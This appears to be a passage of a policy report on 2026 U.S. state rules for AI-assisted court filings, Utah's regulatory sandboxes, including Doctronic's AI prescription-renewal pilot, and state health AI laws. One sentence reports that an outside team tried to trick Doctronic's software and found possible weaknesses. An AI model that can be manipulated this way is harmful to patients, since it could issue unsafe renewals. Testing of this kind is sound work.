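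The model rule is optional, but this is easy to miss. In a notice the day after Part 161 took effect, the New York State Unified Court System (2026) told lawyers that the new rule required them to review AI-assisted papers carefully, although that duty appears only in the model text. The policy is also weaker than it sounds because it uses "should not" rather than "may not". According to an article for the New York State Bar Association, judges keep discretion over their own AI rules. Mondaq's *New York's Part 161* advised lawyers to look up the assigned judge's requirements at the start of each case, because many state and federal judges in New York had gone further than Part 161.

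An advisory committee of more than 40 members, including judges, lawyers and academics, drafted the model rule. In the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), the committee considered whether existing duties made a rule unnecessary. It decided that without one, judges would write inconsistent rules, as federal judges had, and cited Grossman and colleagues on the resulting confusion. It advised against bans because everyday software now includes AI, so people may use it without knowing. It left the model rule optional to respect judges' independence, and thought the rule's main value would be teaching people that AI invents cases.

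The advisory council of New York's Commercial Division, which hears business disputes, had opposed disclosure for a different reason when it proposed an AI rule for that court alone in June 2025. According to *A Tool to Locate But Not Analyze* (2025), the council thought business litigants "would respond negatively" to unnecessary disclosure or certification. Similarly, local rulemakers occasionally told Clopton and Levy that they hoped to attract cases. The AI committee recommended against the council's proposal, mainly because it wanted any such rule to apply in all the state's courts.

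The public could comment on Part 161 from November 17 to December 29, 2025, according to the New York State Office of Court Administration's *Requests Public Comment* (2026). The draft covered generative AI, but the version adopted on March 25 covers AI in general, under a definition that could include a grammar checker. The order gives no reason for the change. Lawyers must remove fake cases whatever software they use, so the change hardly affects that duty. But under the model rule, users should also understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations", and the broader definition gives them more tools to understand.

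Williams (2026), who works for a New York appellate court, studied the state's AI rules and guidance and argues in *From Process to Evidence* that nobody can properly meet that expectation yet. Checking a citation is a defined task with good software for it, but understanding a tool's limits would take evidence of how often it fails at a given legal task, how badly, and how likely the user is to notice, and that evidence does not exist. Williams found that institutions make up for its absence with training, checklists and human review, and that this is hardest for those with the least capacity to do it, such as legal aid programs told to track their own error rates.

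More than 200 judges and court employees tested Microsoft's Copilot Chat for two months before a planned release to all staff, and most of their feedback was positive. But the court system adopted the model rule based only on argument and public comment.

Bills pending in New York's legislature in July 2026 would bring disclosure back, overriding the courts' policy against it. They would require a separate affidavit with every paper drafted with generative AI, disclosing the use and certifying that a human had verified the result. The bar association's article objects that the bills' definition of generative AI would cover Google Translate and the software that makes scanned pages searchable. It adds that the bills set no penalty for omitting the affidavit.

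### Florida replaces its local orders

Florida's judges began discussing a common rule in February 2024, when the chief judges of the state's appeals courts referred the question to two rules committees of the Florida Bar. Mark Klingensmith, who wrote the referral letter, wanted the courts "to speak with one voice". According to Florida Bar News' *AI missteps in court filings prompt Florida Bar rules review*, he said the judges had known of no incidents in Florida at the time. A subcommittee considered borrowing the federal Rule 11 or similar language from Virginia. Judge Matt Whyte, who corresponded with the subcommittee, preferred to adopt Rule 11 in full and favored "shamelessly adapting" what works elsewhere.

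By spring 2026, several of Florida's judicial circuits, the state's regional trial court divisions, had issued their own orders requiring disclosure and certification. The Seventh Circuit's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Filers of Court Documents* (2026) applies to any lawyer or self-represented litigant who used generative AI to prepare a filing.

The Supreme Court of Florida then acted on its own initiative. Under *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), which all seven justices agreed to, everyone who signs a court paper, with or without a law license, now also represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". After giving the signer notice and a chance to be heard, a judge may impose sanctions ranging from a reprimand to contempt or dismissal of the case.

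On the same day, Florida Chief Justice Carlos Muñiz barred the state's courts from imposing, by any means, their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy. He called the circuits' orders reasonable but said they had created a "patchwork". Judges may still warn people about AI and the penalties for inaccurate filings. Four days later, Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit rescinded its AI order in *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026).

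Florida's text is stricter than the federal proposal that Barksdale modeled on it. Florida signers have long represented, "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", that there are good grounds for a document. The new item has no such qualification, so a lawyer who checks every case but mistypes a volume number has made an inaccurate representation. Judges decide whether to punish such errors and presumably won't, but unlike Rule 11, the text gives lawyers no 21-day period to withdraw a bad filing.

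The court adopted the rule before taking comments, which were due August 11. *A Positive Step* (2026), a blog post that welcomed the amendment, noted that comments usually come before adoption and that the decision leaves the Florida Bar's own rules for lawyers unchanged. Black (2026), in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, described the amendment as additional guidance for everyone who signs papers submitted to Florida's courts.

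### Proposals in Texas and California

Texas has moved more slowly and written a more detailed text. The Texas Supreme Court Advisory Committee already had possible AI rule amendments before it in 2024 (*SCAC Meeting Materials August 16 2024*, 2024). *SCAC Meeting Agenda June 5 2026* (2026) lists two further memos on "hallucinated" citations, from January and May 2026.

The Supreme Court of Texas then issued the proposal on June 26 in its *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026). Anyone who signs a filing would represent that they had verified its accuracy, including that the "legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". The duty would apply equally to lawyers and self-represented litigants, whether or not they used AI.

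The Texas proposal would also make carelessness easier to punish. At present a judge can impose sanctions under Rule 13 only if a filing is groundless and the signer acted in bad faith or to harass someone. Under the new text, groundlessness, bad faith, harassment or a failure to verify would each be enough. But judges would have to presume good faith and keep sanctions proportionate. Before dismissing a case, they would have to try lighter sanctions or explain why those would not work.

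The court took comments until September 1 and expected the rule to take effect on October 1. In October, Demir still described it as a proposal.

The proposed Texas rule would leave local AI orders in place, including a severe one. Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* describes a Texas court that makes every filer certify that a Texas-licensed attorney verified any AI-generated content. A tenant who uses ChatGPT because she can't afford a lawyer would have to find one to comply.

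California treats courts and lawyers separately. Demir reports that the state requires its courts to adopt policies on the use of generative AI that address invented output. These policies govern the courts' own use of the software, and their details may vary because each court adopts its own. The State Bar of California has proposed amending the professional rule on candor to require lawyers to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, but this too was still a proposal in October 2026. Even if California adopts it, the amendment would bind only lawyers, and most of the American cases in Charlotin's database involve people without a lawyer.

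### The order in Cabarrus County

The North Carolina Supreme Court has no rule or policy on AI. Denning, a professor at the University of North Carolina, found that only one trial court district in the state, the one covering Cabarrus County near Charlotte, had adopted an order on AI, and that order is detailed. A Charlotte lawyer must attach a certificate about AI to a brief filed in the federal court there, but no trial court order requires one in the state courthouse.

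Judge Martin McGee issued the Cabarrus order in July 2024 and replaced it in December 2025. The revised order requires lawyers and parties to disclose when they use AI to generate or alter evidence, generally 90 days before trial, but not when they use it to draft pleadings or other papers that argue their case. For example, a lawyer must disclose using AI to sharpen the voices on a recording, but not using it to write a motion about the recording. A chart with the order shows which common uses require disclosure.

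The distinction makes sense because anyone can look up a cited case without knowing who or what wrote the brief. An altered recording may show no trace of the change, so the other side needs to know how it was made and have time to hire an expert. The order's stated reason is the delay, since learning of the problem mid-trial could deny a party a fair hearing. The order will not catch forgers, who have no reason to disclose anything. The federal evidence committee faces the same difficulty with deepfakes.

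McGee's own judgment seems to have prompted the revision. RAILS's *News & Updates* (2026), a newsletter from a Duke University group on AI in legal services where McGee is a fellow, explains that existing professional rules already cover accuracy and candor. McGee also wanted an order that would last as the tools change. Neither RAILS nor Denning gives a count of disclosures, disputes or fake citations from the 16 months when the first order was in force. RAILS mentions feedback only as something McGee was inviting by email after the new order came out.

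Other courts may adopt the order before anyone measures its effects, since McGee is working on a model version that they can adapt to their needs. The Cabarrus court could easily gather some evidence by counting the disclosures and noting how often a dispute over AI evidence still came up during trial. One county will produce few such cases, so the count would be more useful if other courts that adopt the model also kept one.

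### Where the states' ideas came from

The states that dropped disclosure mostly relied on duties that already existed. The Illinois Supreme Court took this position before New York, in a policy that Denning quotes: "Disclosure of AI use should not be required in a pleading." New York's policy is similar in wording and substance, and its committee had reviewed other jurisdictions' rules, so it may have borrowed from Illinois. But the committee also gave its own argument, that there is no reason to require disclosure if someone has checked the paper properly.

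That argument leaves out one use of disclosure, showing judges which briefs to check. A signature that means the same thing on every brief cannot do that. The value of disclosure for this purpose depends on how many people disclose honestly and whether judges act on it, and no state had measured either. Cheap software that checks every citation would make it less valuable.

Texas clearly borrowed from Florida. The Texas proposal for appeals courts includes a comment that its sanctions provision is meant "to avoid uncertainty" about judges' authority and does not comment on their existing powers "by negative implication or otherwise". Florida's justices had used the same phrases four weeks earlier. Texas's own work on fake citations predates Florida's rule, so it probably took the wording and not the idea. It cannot have learned from the results, because Florida's rule had been in force for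 only 11 days. The states in Volden's study, by contrast, copied programs that had already succeeded.

States learned from local orders that they multiplied and conflicted. Florida's justices gave this as their main reason for a statewide rule, though UNC Law Library inferred that the burden on court staff of checking citations must have influenced them. Neither reason is evidence that disclosure had failed to prevent fake citations.

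Florida's change could still produce such evidence, because some circuits had AI orders before June 15 and others did not. Suppose errors fell from 0.8 to 0.7 per 1,000 filings in circuits that lost an order, and from 1.0 to 0.7 in the rest. If errors would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, the smaller fall suggests that the old orders had been preventing about 0.2 errors per 1,000 filings. The study would be difficult because the orders were only months old and public archives cover state courts poorly. Florida's ban also rules out any future local trial of disclosure.

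New York's optional rule makes comparison easier. Judges who adopt the model text use the same wording, which federal judges seldom do, and a researcher could compare their courtrooms with those of judges who did not adopt it. Someone would have to record when each judge adopted the text, and the judges who choose to adopt it may already be the most watchful, which could skew the comparison.

### What still differs between states

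A statewide text helps lawyers who practice in only one state. Lawyers who practice in several must still deal with differences in what the three texts cover.

| Problem in a filing | New York's model rule | Florida's new item | Texas proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Invented quotation from a real case | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Real case with an invented holding | Probably covered | Unclear | Covered |
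| Debatable reading of a real case | Not covered | Probably not covered | Expressly excluded |
| Invented fact | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Omission of a controlling case | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Older duties fill some of these gaps. For example, a Florida lawyer who invents a fact has no "good grounds" for the filing. The gap in the last row is harder to fix. Williams points out that nothing in an AI-written brief shows what is missing, so the only way to find an omitted case is to do the research again. One New York judge has called the neglect of controlling appellate decisions a major problem with AI-assisted filings. A lawyer could verify every citation in a brief that omits a controlling case, satisfy all three texts and still mislead the court.

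For errors that a reader can find, the differences between states create little extra work for careful lawyers. Someone who checks every citation, quotation, holding and fact has done what all three texts require, without needing to know how they differ. But a lawyer can check everything and still break a disclosure rule by not knowing about it. If New York's legislature passes its affidavit bills, lawyers from other states will have to learn that requirement separately.

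## Utah's supervised trials in law and medicine

New York and Florida adopted their 2026 rules on court papers without arranging for anyone to measure the results. Utah has two programs, known as regulatory sandboxes, that suspend some rules for approved providers on the condition that they accept supervision and report data. The Utah Supreme Court opened one for legal services in 2020. A state office created in 2024 runs the other, for companies that use AI. The office's best-known agreement lets software renew prescriptions.

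A sandbox shifts the cost of gathering evidence to companies. Judges have little reason to measure the effects of their own rules, but a company in a sandbox must collect figures to operate lawfully. It also has a strong interest in the results.

### The legal services sandbox

In most states only lawyers may give legal advice, and nonlawyers may not own a share of a law firm. Utah's highest court relaxed both restrictions for approved providers through Standing Order No. 15, an order of the full court. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, by IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, describes the program as the first of its kind in the country. According to IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation*, the court's stated aim was an affordable, competitive market in good legal services.

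The court regulates these providers according to the risk they pose to customers. An investor-owned company whose lawyers do all the legal work is a fairly low risk. One where nonlawyers or software give advice with no lawyer involved is a higher risk and gets closer supervision. The court's order lists three harms to watch for: a wrong legal result, a right lost through ignorance or bad advice, and a service the customer did not need.

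The program grew quickly at first. In its early months, its office received more than 30 applications and recommended 18, and 12 companies were taking part, according to the Libertas Institute, a Utah advocacy group. The court later extended the trial to seven years (Law360's *Utah Legal Sandbox Extension May Spur More Investments*), so it would end in August 2027.

Complaints are a poor measure of the three harms because, like the counts of fabricated citations, they miss errors that nobody notices. Suppose a woman pays for help with a debt lawsuit, and the adviser fails to notice that the debt is too old to collect. She settles for half, is pleased with the result and never complains. Having lawyers read a random sample of finished files would avoid this problem.

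IAALS is evaluating the program in four interim reports covering August 2020 to February 2025. IAALS's *Utah's Sandbox* lists among its sources the providers' monthly activity reports, surveys of the providers and discussions with the sandbox's leaders. The providers and leaders have a stake in the program, and so to some extent does IAALS, because the court built the sandbox largely on a model that IAALS published in 2019. In the Civil Justice Reform Act trial, by contrast, the courts hired RAND rather than the Brookings task force whose proposals had led to the Act.

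The fourth report estimates the sandbox's social return on investment, its economic and social value relative to what people put into it. IAALS calls the study one of the most detailed of its kind. The estimate depends on what customers would otherwise have done. If a customer would have gone without help, the whole value of the service counts as a gain. If she would have hired a lawyer for $500 and paid $200 instead, the gain is at most $300. Providers' monthly reports can count these customers but can't show what each would otherwise have done.

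IAALS scheduled the last two reports for November 2025 and January 2026, more than five years after the sandbox opened. The Federal Judicial Center took about as long with its discovery pilot. The court could act without waiting for the reports, since it receives the monthly data and can end the program or change the rules itself.

### Doctronic's permission to renew prescriptions

The Utah Legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024. If a state rule hinders an AI product, the office can offer the company an agreement that relaxes the rule for that product alone. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces the rule must also sign, and the agreement's main purpose is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. The first term can last at most 12 months, with up to two extensions of a year each. The office must send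 the legislature a public report every year before November 30.

The earliest agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, whose software helps diagnose certain dental conditions (JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*). The office then reached an agreement with Doctronic, which had run a free medical chatbot since 2023. Doctronic wanted its software to renew prescriptions, with physicians eventually checking only a sample.

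In the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Utah's licensing division agreed not to treat Doctronic's prescription renewals as unlicensed medical practice or discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber. The contract preserved patients' right to sue. Utah could not waive federal law, but the Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

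Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. Both of the company's founders were among the study's authors. The study also tested the ability to work out what is wrong with a new patient, while a renewal requires noticing that something has changed in a patient who seems stable.

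A patient who wants a renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens an account, proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or label.
2. The software checks the name and dose and looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of filled prescriptions.
3. The software asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
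4. The software either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The software is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

Under the proposal attached to the contract, Doctronic was to pay for the identity checks. But Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that the company was charging patients $4 per renewal, which the company said covered identity verification and retrieving medical records. The fee may have been permitted, because the office's director can approve changes to the proposal in writing.

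The original list had 191 drugs, including birth control and common treatments for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, depression and asthma. It left out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The office says the list also excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but this is doubtful because metformin and several statins were on it. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that kidney tests matter for patients on metformin and liver tests for those on statins.

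### Three phases of review

The contract set out how physicians' involvement would shrink as the number of patients grew.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

The office later changed the first threshold. Each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval before it can move to phase 2. This is an improvement because 250 renewals of blood pressure pills provide little information about blood thinners.

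Even so, 250 is a small number for finding rare mistakes. If reviewers find no serious error in $n$ cases, the highest error rate that remains plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the first 250 renewals produce no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent at 95 percent confidence, so a clean record can't rule out one serious error in every 100 renewals. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 78 percent chance of seeing no errors in the first 250. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 renewals without an error. The drug list has at least nine classes, so if the office used those as its groups, phase 1 would cover about 2,250 prescriptions, but no more than 250 in any class.

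Published accounts of phase 2 also differ. The contract calls for a physician to review every renewal afterward, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a review of 10 percent of cases.

Doctronic must report every month how many renewals its software approved and denied, how often physicians agreed, what users complained about, and any harm to a patient "of which Participant becomes aware". It must also supply a random sample of redacted cases, and a final report within 30 days of the contract's end. The contract lists measures to track, such as the share of decisions on which physicians and the software agree, but sets no required level for any of them.

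### What the first results show

After about three months, the office published a status report on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated none of its disagreements with physicians worse than "minor-to-moderate" on a published risk scale. An outside team that tried to trick the software found possible weaknesses, though the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measures of them for later phases.

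In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months as percentages. Converted to numbers of patients, they work out roughly as follows for every 1,000 requests.

| Decision | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommends renewal | 720 |
| First physician agrees | 655 |
| First physician wants more information, second approves | 43 |
| Neither physician approves | 22 |
| Software passes the case to a physician | 280 |
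| Physician agrees that this was appropriate | 193 |
| Physician finds it overly cautious | 87 |

The office welcomed the software's caution. It wrote in a data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, that less caution would improve access in the long term, "but we aren't rushing to see that happen."

The state reported that the first physician agreed with 91 percent of recommended renewals, and that at least one of two physicians agreed with 97 percent. The second figure overstates agreement because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could add approvals but never remove them. Second physicians approved about 6 percent of all recommended renewals after the first had questioned them. If second physicians are on the whole as strict as first ones, they would probably have questioned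 another 6 percent that the first approved, and both physicians would then have approved only about 85 percent.

None of these rates measures whether the renewals were right, because the reviewers judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to learn that a patient had recently developed kidney disease, the reviewing physician probably wouldn't know either, and both would make the same mistake. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, a conflict of interest that the office has since removed by starting an independent review. That review will find missing facts only if the new reviewers can see the patient's other records.

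The software may also have changed since it produced these results. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing how often it was too cautious. That might help patients, but the software would then automatically renew some cases like the 280 that were referred. Those cases are harder, so the phase 1 rates would no longer apply.

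### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. The board argued that every refill requires clinical judgment and that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician still approved every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They also complained that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed a letter outside a public meeting. For the later phases, which were the point of the experiment, they promised that clinicians would review renewals soon after the software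 issued them, and would then review a random sample. This only partly answered the board, which wanted a clinician's judgment before every refill.

Critics also objected that Doctronic did not have to consult patients' full medical records. In its May memorandum, the office considered requiring Doctronic to get the records or arrange a free video visit, requiring it to recommend this but letting patients decline, or making no change. The office chose the second option, with Doctronic recording each patient's reason for declining.

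The office mainly argued that ordinary care often proceeds without full records too. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own file, and telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for people they have never met. Strictly requiring full records might also exclude the patients who need the service most, since by one estimate 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But the office conceded that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and an emergency doctor can examine them. It also acknowledged that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, the only kind the pilot covers.

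Its second argument was that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records mattered most. But the same memorandum proposed new conditions for drugs still on the list, which weakens the argument. Patients taking certain blood thinners would need screening for signs of bleeding, physician visits and current laboratory results. Those taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The office also recommended dropping flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and has since removed both it and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

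The office could have used this opportunity to run an experiment, randomly requiring records for half the patients and only recommending them for the rest. After a few hundred patients, it would have known how many people a strict rule turned away and how often the records changed a physician's mind. Patients' reasons for declining will help explain the obstacles, but they can't show what the missing records would have contained.

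The memorandum also dealt with liability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewal decisions. It now bars companies in its program from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry insurance or self-insure. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, still thinks it is unclear whether the company behind the software would bear a doctor's usual responsibility, because courts have not yet had to decide (Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026)).

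### Who takes part, and compared with whom

Doctronic applied to join the program, and its patients choose to use it. They need a phone or computer, proof of identity and a medication bottle to photograph, and they must be organized enough to request a renewal. The office admits to "an unknown self-selection bias in users" and expects the pilot's monitoring to address it. More monitoring of the same volunteers won't do that, because the office would need to know how they differ from patients who renew in other ways.

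The case for benefits has the same gap. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medicine, and about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. He also told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts". But many of those patients might have obtained their pills anyway with a phone call. The service would then have saved them time and annoyance but not prevented any missed doses.

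Surescripts records could help settle this. Doctronic already checks them for each patient, and the dates of filled prescriptions show gaps in treatment. The office could compare patients' gaps in the year before and the year after they join with those of similar patients at an ordinary clinic over the same period. To study safety, it could mix Doctronic's cases with renewals issued by clinic physicians and have reviewers judge them all without knowing which were which. If the reviewers also questioned 9 percent of the clinic physicians' renewals, Doctronic's 91 percent would look normal.

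The state may now have suitable partners. In October 2026 the office signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several companies to test tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026)). Both health systems have many patients who renew prescriptions in the usual way.

Besides responding to complaints, the office samples cases, must by law audit participants, and has promised to have outside experts check their claims. In phase 1 a physician reviews every case. The objection about unnoticed errors becomes stronger in phase 3, when 90 to 95 percent of renewals would go through without a physician's review. A patient whose kidneys are slowly failing may blame age rather than the pill. To find such cases, someone would have to track patients' hospital visits and test results for a year or more,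 which the contract doesn't require.

### Later pilots and the present status

Utah has extended the approach to other products. Legion Health's software may renew some psychiatric drugs, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and must call in a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. In October 2026 the office added three more pilots, covering refills, pelvic floor therapy and acne (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026)). The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because its software can diagnose mild acne and prescribe a cream. Vaidya (2026) noted in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the new pilots could eventually provide treatment without human review.

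The newest pilots have stricter terms. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To move past this stage, the software must match physicians' decisions at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases, without missing any condition that should have stopped a prescription. Companies must report a severe injury within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. Doctronic's agreement with physicians was 91 percent by one measure and 97 percent by another, so the office needs to specify which measure counts toward the 95 percent threshold.

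The office also changed when the trial period starts. Doctronic's 12 months began when the parties signed in October 2025, but the service did not open until January, so the company lost more than two months of its trial. Under the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's year starts when patients can first use the product.

Doctronic was still in phase 1 in mid-2026, and its first term ended in October. The contract allows one extension of up to a year. Any continuation is the office's decision, according to its FAQ, which already covers the October pilots but lists no such decision.

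### How the two trials score

| Condition for usable evidence | Legal services sandbox | Doctronic pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules differ in known ways from known dates | Mostly met: the court approves each provider | Partly met: the contract is public, but its terms and possibly the software changed midway |
| Outcomes measured alike | Partly met: monthly reports, but complaints miss much of the harm | Partly met: agreement rates, with no passing score |
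| Fair comparison | Not met | Not met |
| Someone reports the results | Met, though slowly | Met for early safety figures, not yet for benefits |
| Someone with power to act reads them | Met: the court runs the trial | Met: the office can end or amend the contract and advise the legislature |

Both sandboxes do much better than court AI rules on the last two conditions. A judge can drop an AI order without telling anyone why, but Doctronic's contract requires a report even if the trial fails. Reporting also let the medical board and other doctors read the drug list and object to particular drugs, and the office removed flecainide within months.

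Neither trial provides a fair comparison, partly because of how the trials are designed. An agreement with one company creates one new service, and everyone who uses it has chosen to. It is therefore easier to detect a dangerous product than to show that a safe one is better than usual care. Another state could reasonably copy Utah's list of excluded drugs or its insurance requirement, but 91 percent agreement is not enough evidence to let software renew prescriptions without a physician.

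Selection also limits what other states can learn from Utah, because the state relaxes its rules for companies with the money and expertise to pass several rounds of review. Mello warned in a medical journal of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes after approval without facing the same scrutiny. A general law based on the pilot could create a similar problem by admitting weaker companies that no one had examined as closely.

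### What supervision costs

Companies that asked for relief bear most of the direct cost, whereas a court's disclosure rule burdens every filer. These companies write detailed safety plans, buy insurance, hire physicians and file monthly reports. If a physician takes five minutes to review a renewal and earns $150 an hour, each review costs $12.50, about three times Doctronic's $4 fee. At that rate, reviewing 2,250 prescriptions would take about 188 hours and cost about $28,000. The acne pilot's two-physician rule would double the cost per case.

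These sums are small for a well-funded company but perhaps not for a clinic with a good idea. Physician review also limits what phase 1 can measure. Doctronic wants to save physicians' time, but its software saves little while a physician checks every renewal. The company can show that saving only after the office reduces the review, which also makes errors harder to find.

The state pays for its own staff, who read the reports, check figures and meet the medical board's working group. Outside clinicians review the proposals, and outside evaluators will now examine new ones too. The work is manageable with a handful of pilots, but it grows with each company because every agreement has its own drug list, stopping rules and reports. Common measures would let one team supervise more companies and make their results comparable.

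Pharmacists also have to decide whether to question a renewal from a system they don't know. Patients accept a risk that the trial is supposed to measure and that many may not be able to judge. The contract requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain, and they can ask for a physician at any point.

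## State AI laws for clinicians and the dispute over a national standard

Utah could let Doctronic's software renew prescriptions because American states decide who may practice medicine. States license and discipline doctors, nurses and therapists, and they regulate much of health insurance. The federal government regulates the products that clinicians use. Under a 1976 statute, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the riskier medical devices, including software that diagnoses disease, before companies can sell them. A state may not set safety requirements for a device that differ from the federal ones.

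The FDA decides whether a company may sell a program that looks for tumors in breast scans. A state can decide whether a radiologist must also read each scan, whether patients must be told that software was involved, and what happens to a radiologist who overlooks an obvious tumor. Fifty years ago, before any program could hold a conversation with a patient, Congress chose uniform national rules for medical devices and left medical practice to the states. A 2016 federal law left more to the states by exempting from FDA device regulation some software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the basis of its advice themselves.

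### Four state laws

| Law | In force since | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, patient messages (AB 3030) | January 2025 | Health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices | Label AI-written clinical messages and tell patients how to reach a person |
| California, coverage decisions (SB 1120) | January 2025 | Health plans and insurers | Leave refusals of care as medically unnecessary to a licensed professional |
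| Illinois, therapy (HB 1806) | August 2025 | Therapists and anyone offering therapy | Keep AI out of therapy itself |
| Texas, diagnosis (SB 1188) | September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI in diagnosis | Review the records AI creates and tell patients about its use |

California requires any message that generative AI writes or speaks to patients about their clinical information to include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a human (the law's text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws). *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* (Morgan Lewis, 2024) explains that the law excludes messages about scheduling and billing, and that the state's medical boards can act against physicians who break it. Under separate rules, companies whose software stores medical information for patients or providers must meet the same confidentiality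 standards as a health care provider, as the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) noted in a paper for its August meeting.

The disclaimer is unnecessary if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. California thus lets clinics choose between disclosure and verification, while many federal judges demand both from lawyers. Software can add a disclaimer automatically, but a doctor who spends one minute on each of 50 messages a day spends 50 minutes reviewing them. Clinics will probably label their messages unless patients dislike the label. A clinic that omits the label has to rely on doctors to read the messages, and patients cannot tell whether a doctor read a message carefully or just clicked to approve it.

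The coverage law has the same weakness. A health plan may use software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, but the software must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not just data about groups. Only a physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The software may approve requests by itself, so human review is required only for decisions to deny, delay or change care, where mistakes hurt patients most.

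But human review can be a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the report is right, a law that requires a doctor's decision could change very little.

The law also leaves out many Californians. Federal law stops states from applying their insurance rules to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, and most Americans with job-based coverage are in such plans. Two people with different employers may have the same insurer's logo on their cards, but only one of them may have the right to a human decision.

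Illinois went further and banned some uses of AI in therapy. The stated purpose of the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is to ensure that licensed or otherwise qualified people deliver therapy. A therapist may use AI for administrative work and supporting tasks such as keeping notes, but the AI may not talk with clients as a therapist would or make treatment decisions. Ceriotti and Fowler, two lawyers who advise Illinois professionals, add that using AI on client information requires the client's informed consent, and that fines run up to $10,000.

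Utah did nearly the opposite and let teenagers use the ElizaChat app under supervision. The two states would make a good test if anyone compared the results. A fair comparison would have to include people who switch from one service to another, just as plaintiffs left Los Angeles for San Francisco to avoid a class-action deadline. An Illinois teenager who can't get a therapy app may see a therapist, get no help, or confide in a general chatbot not sold as therapy. Counting therapy apps before and after the ban would make the law look successful in all three cases.

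No one appears to have published measurements of how any of these four laws affects patients or what it costs to comply. That absence is only weak evidence that the laws have no effect, because the California and Illinois laws did not provide for a study. The laws' texts and starting dates are public, which researchers cannot count on with judges' standing orders.

California's coverage law would be the easiest to study. Patients there can ask for an independent medical review when a health plan refuses care, and the state publishes the outcomes. If the law made plans more careful about refusing care, reviewers should have overturned a smaller share of refusals after January 2025. But most patients never appeal, and the law might prompt more of them to do so, which would change the mix of refusals that reviewers see.

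### From a moratorium to competing bills

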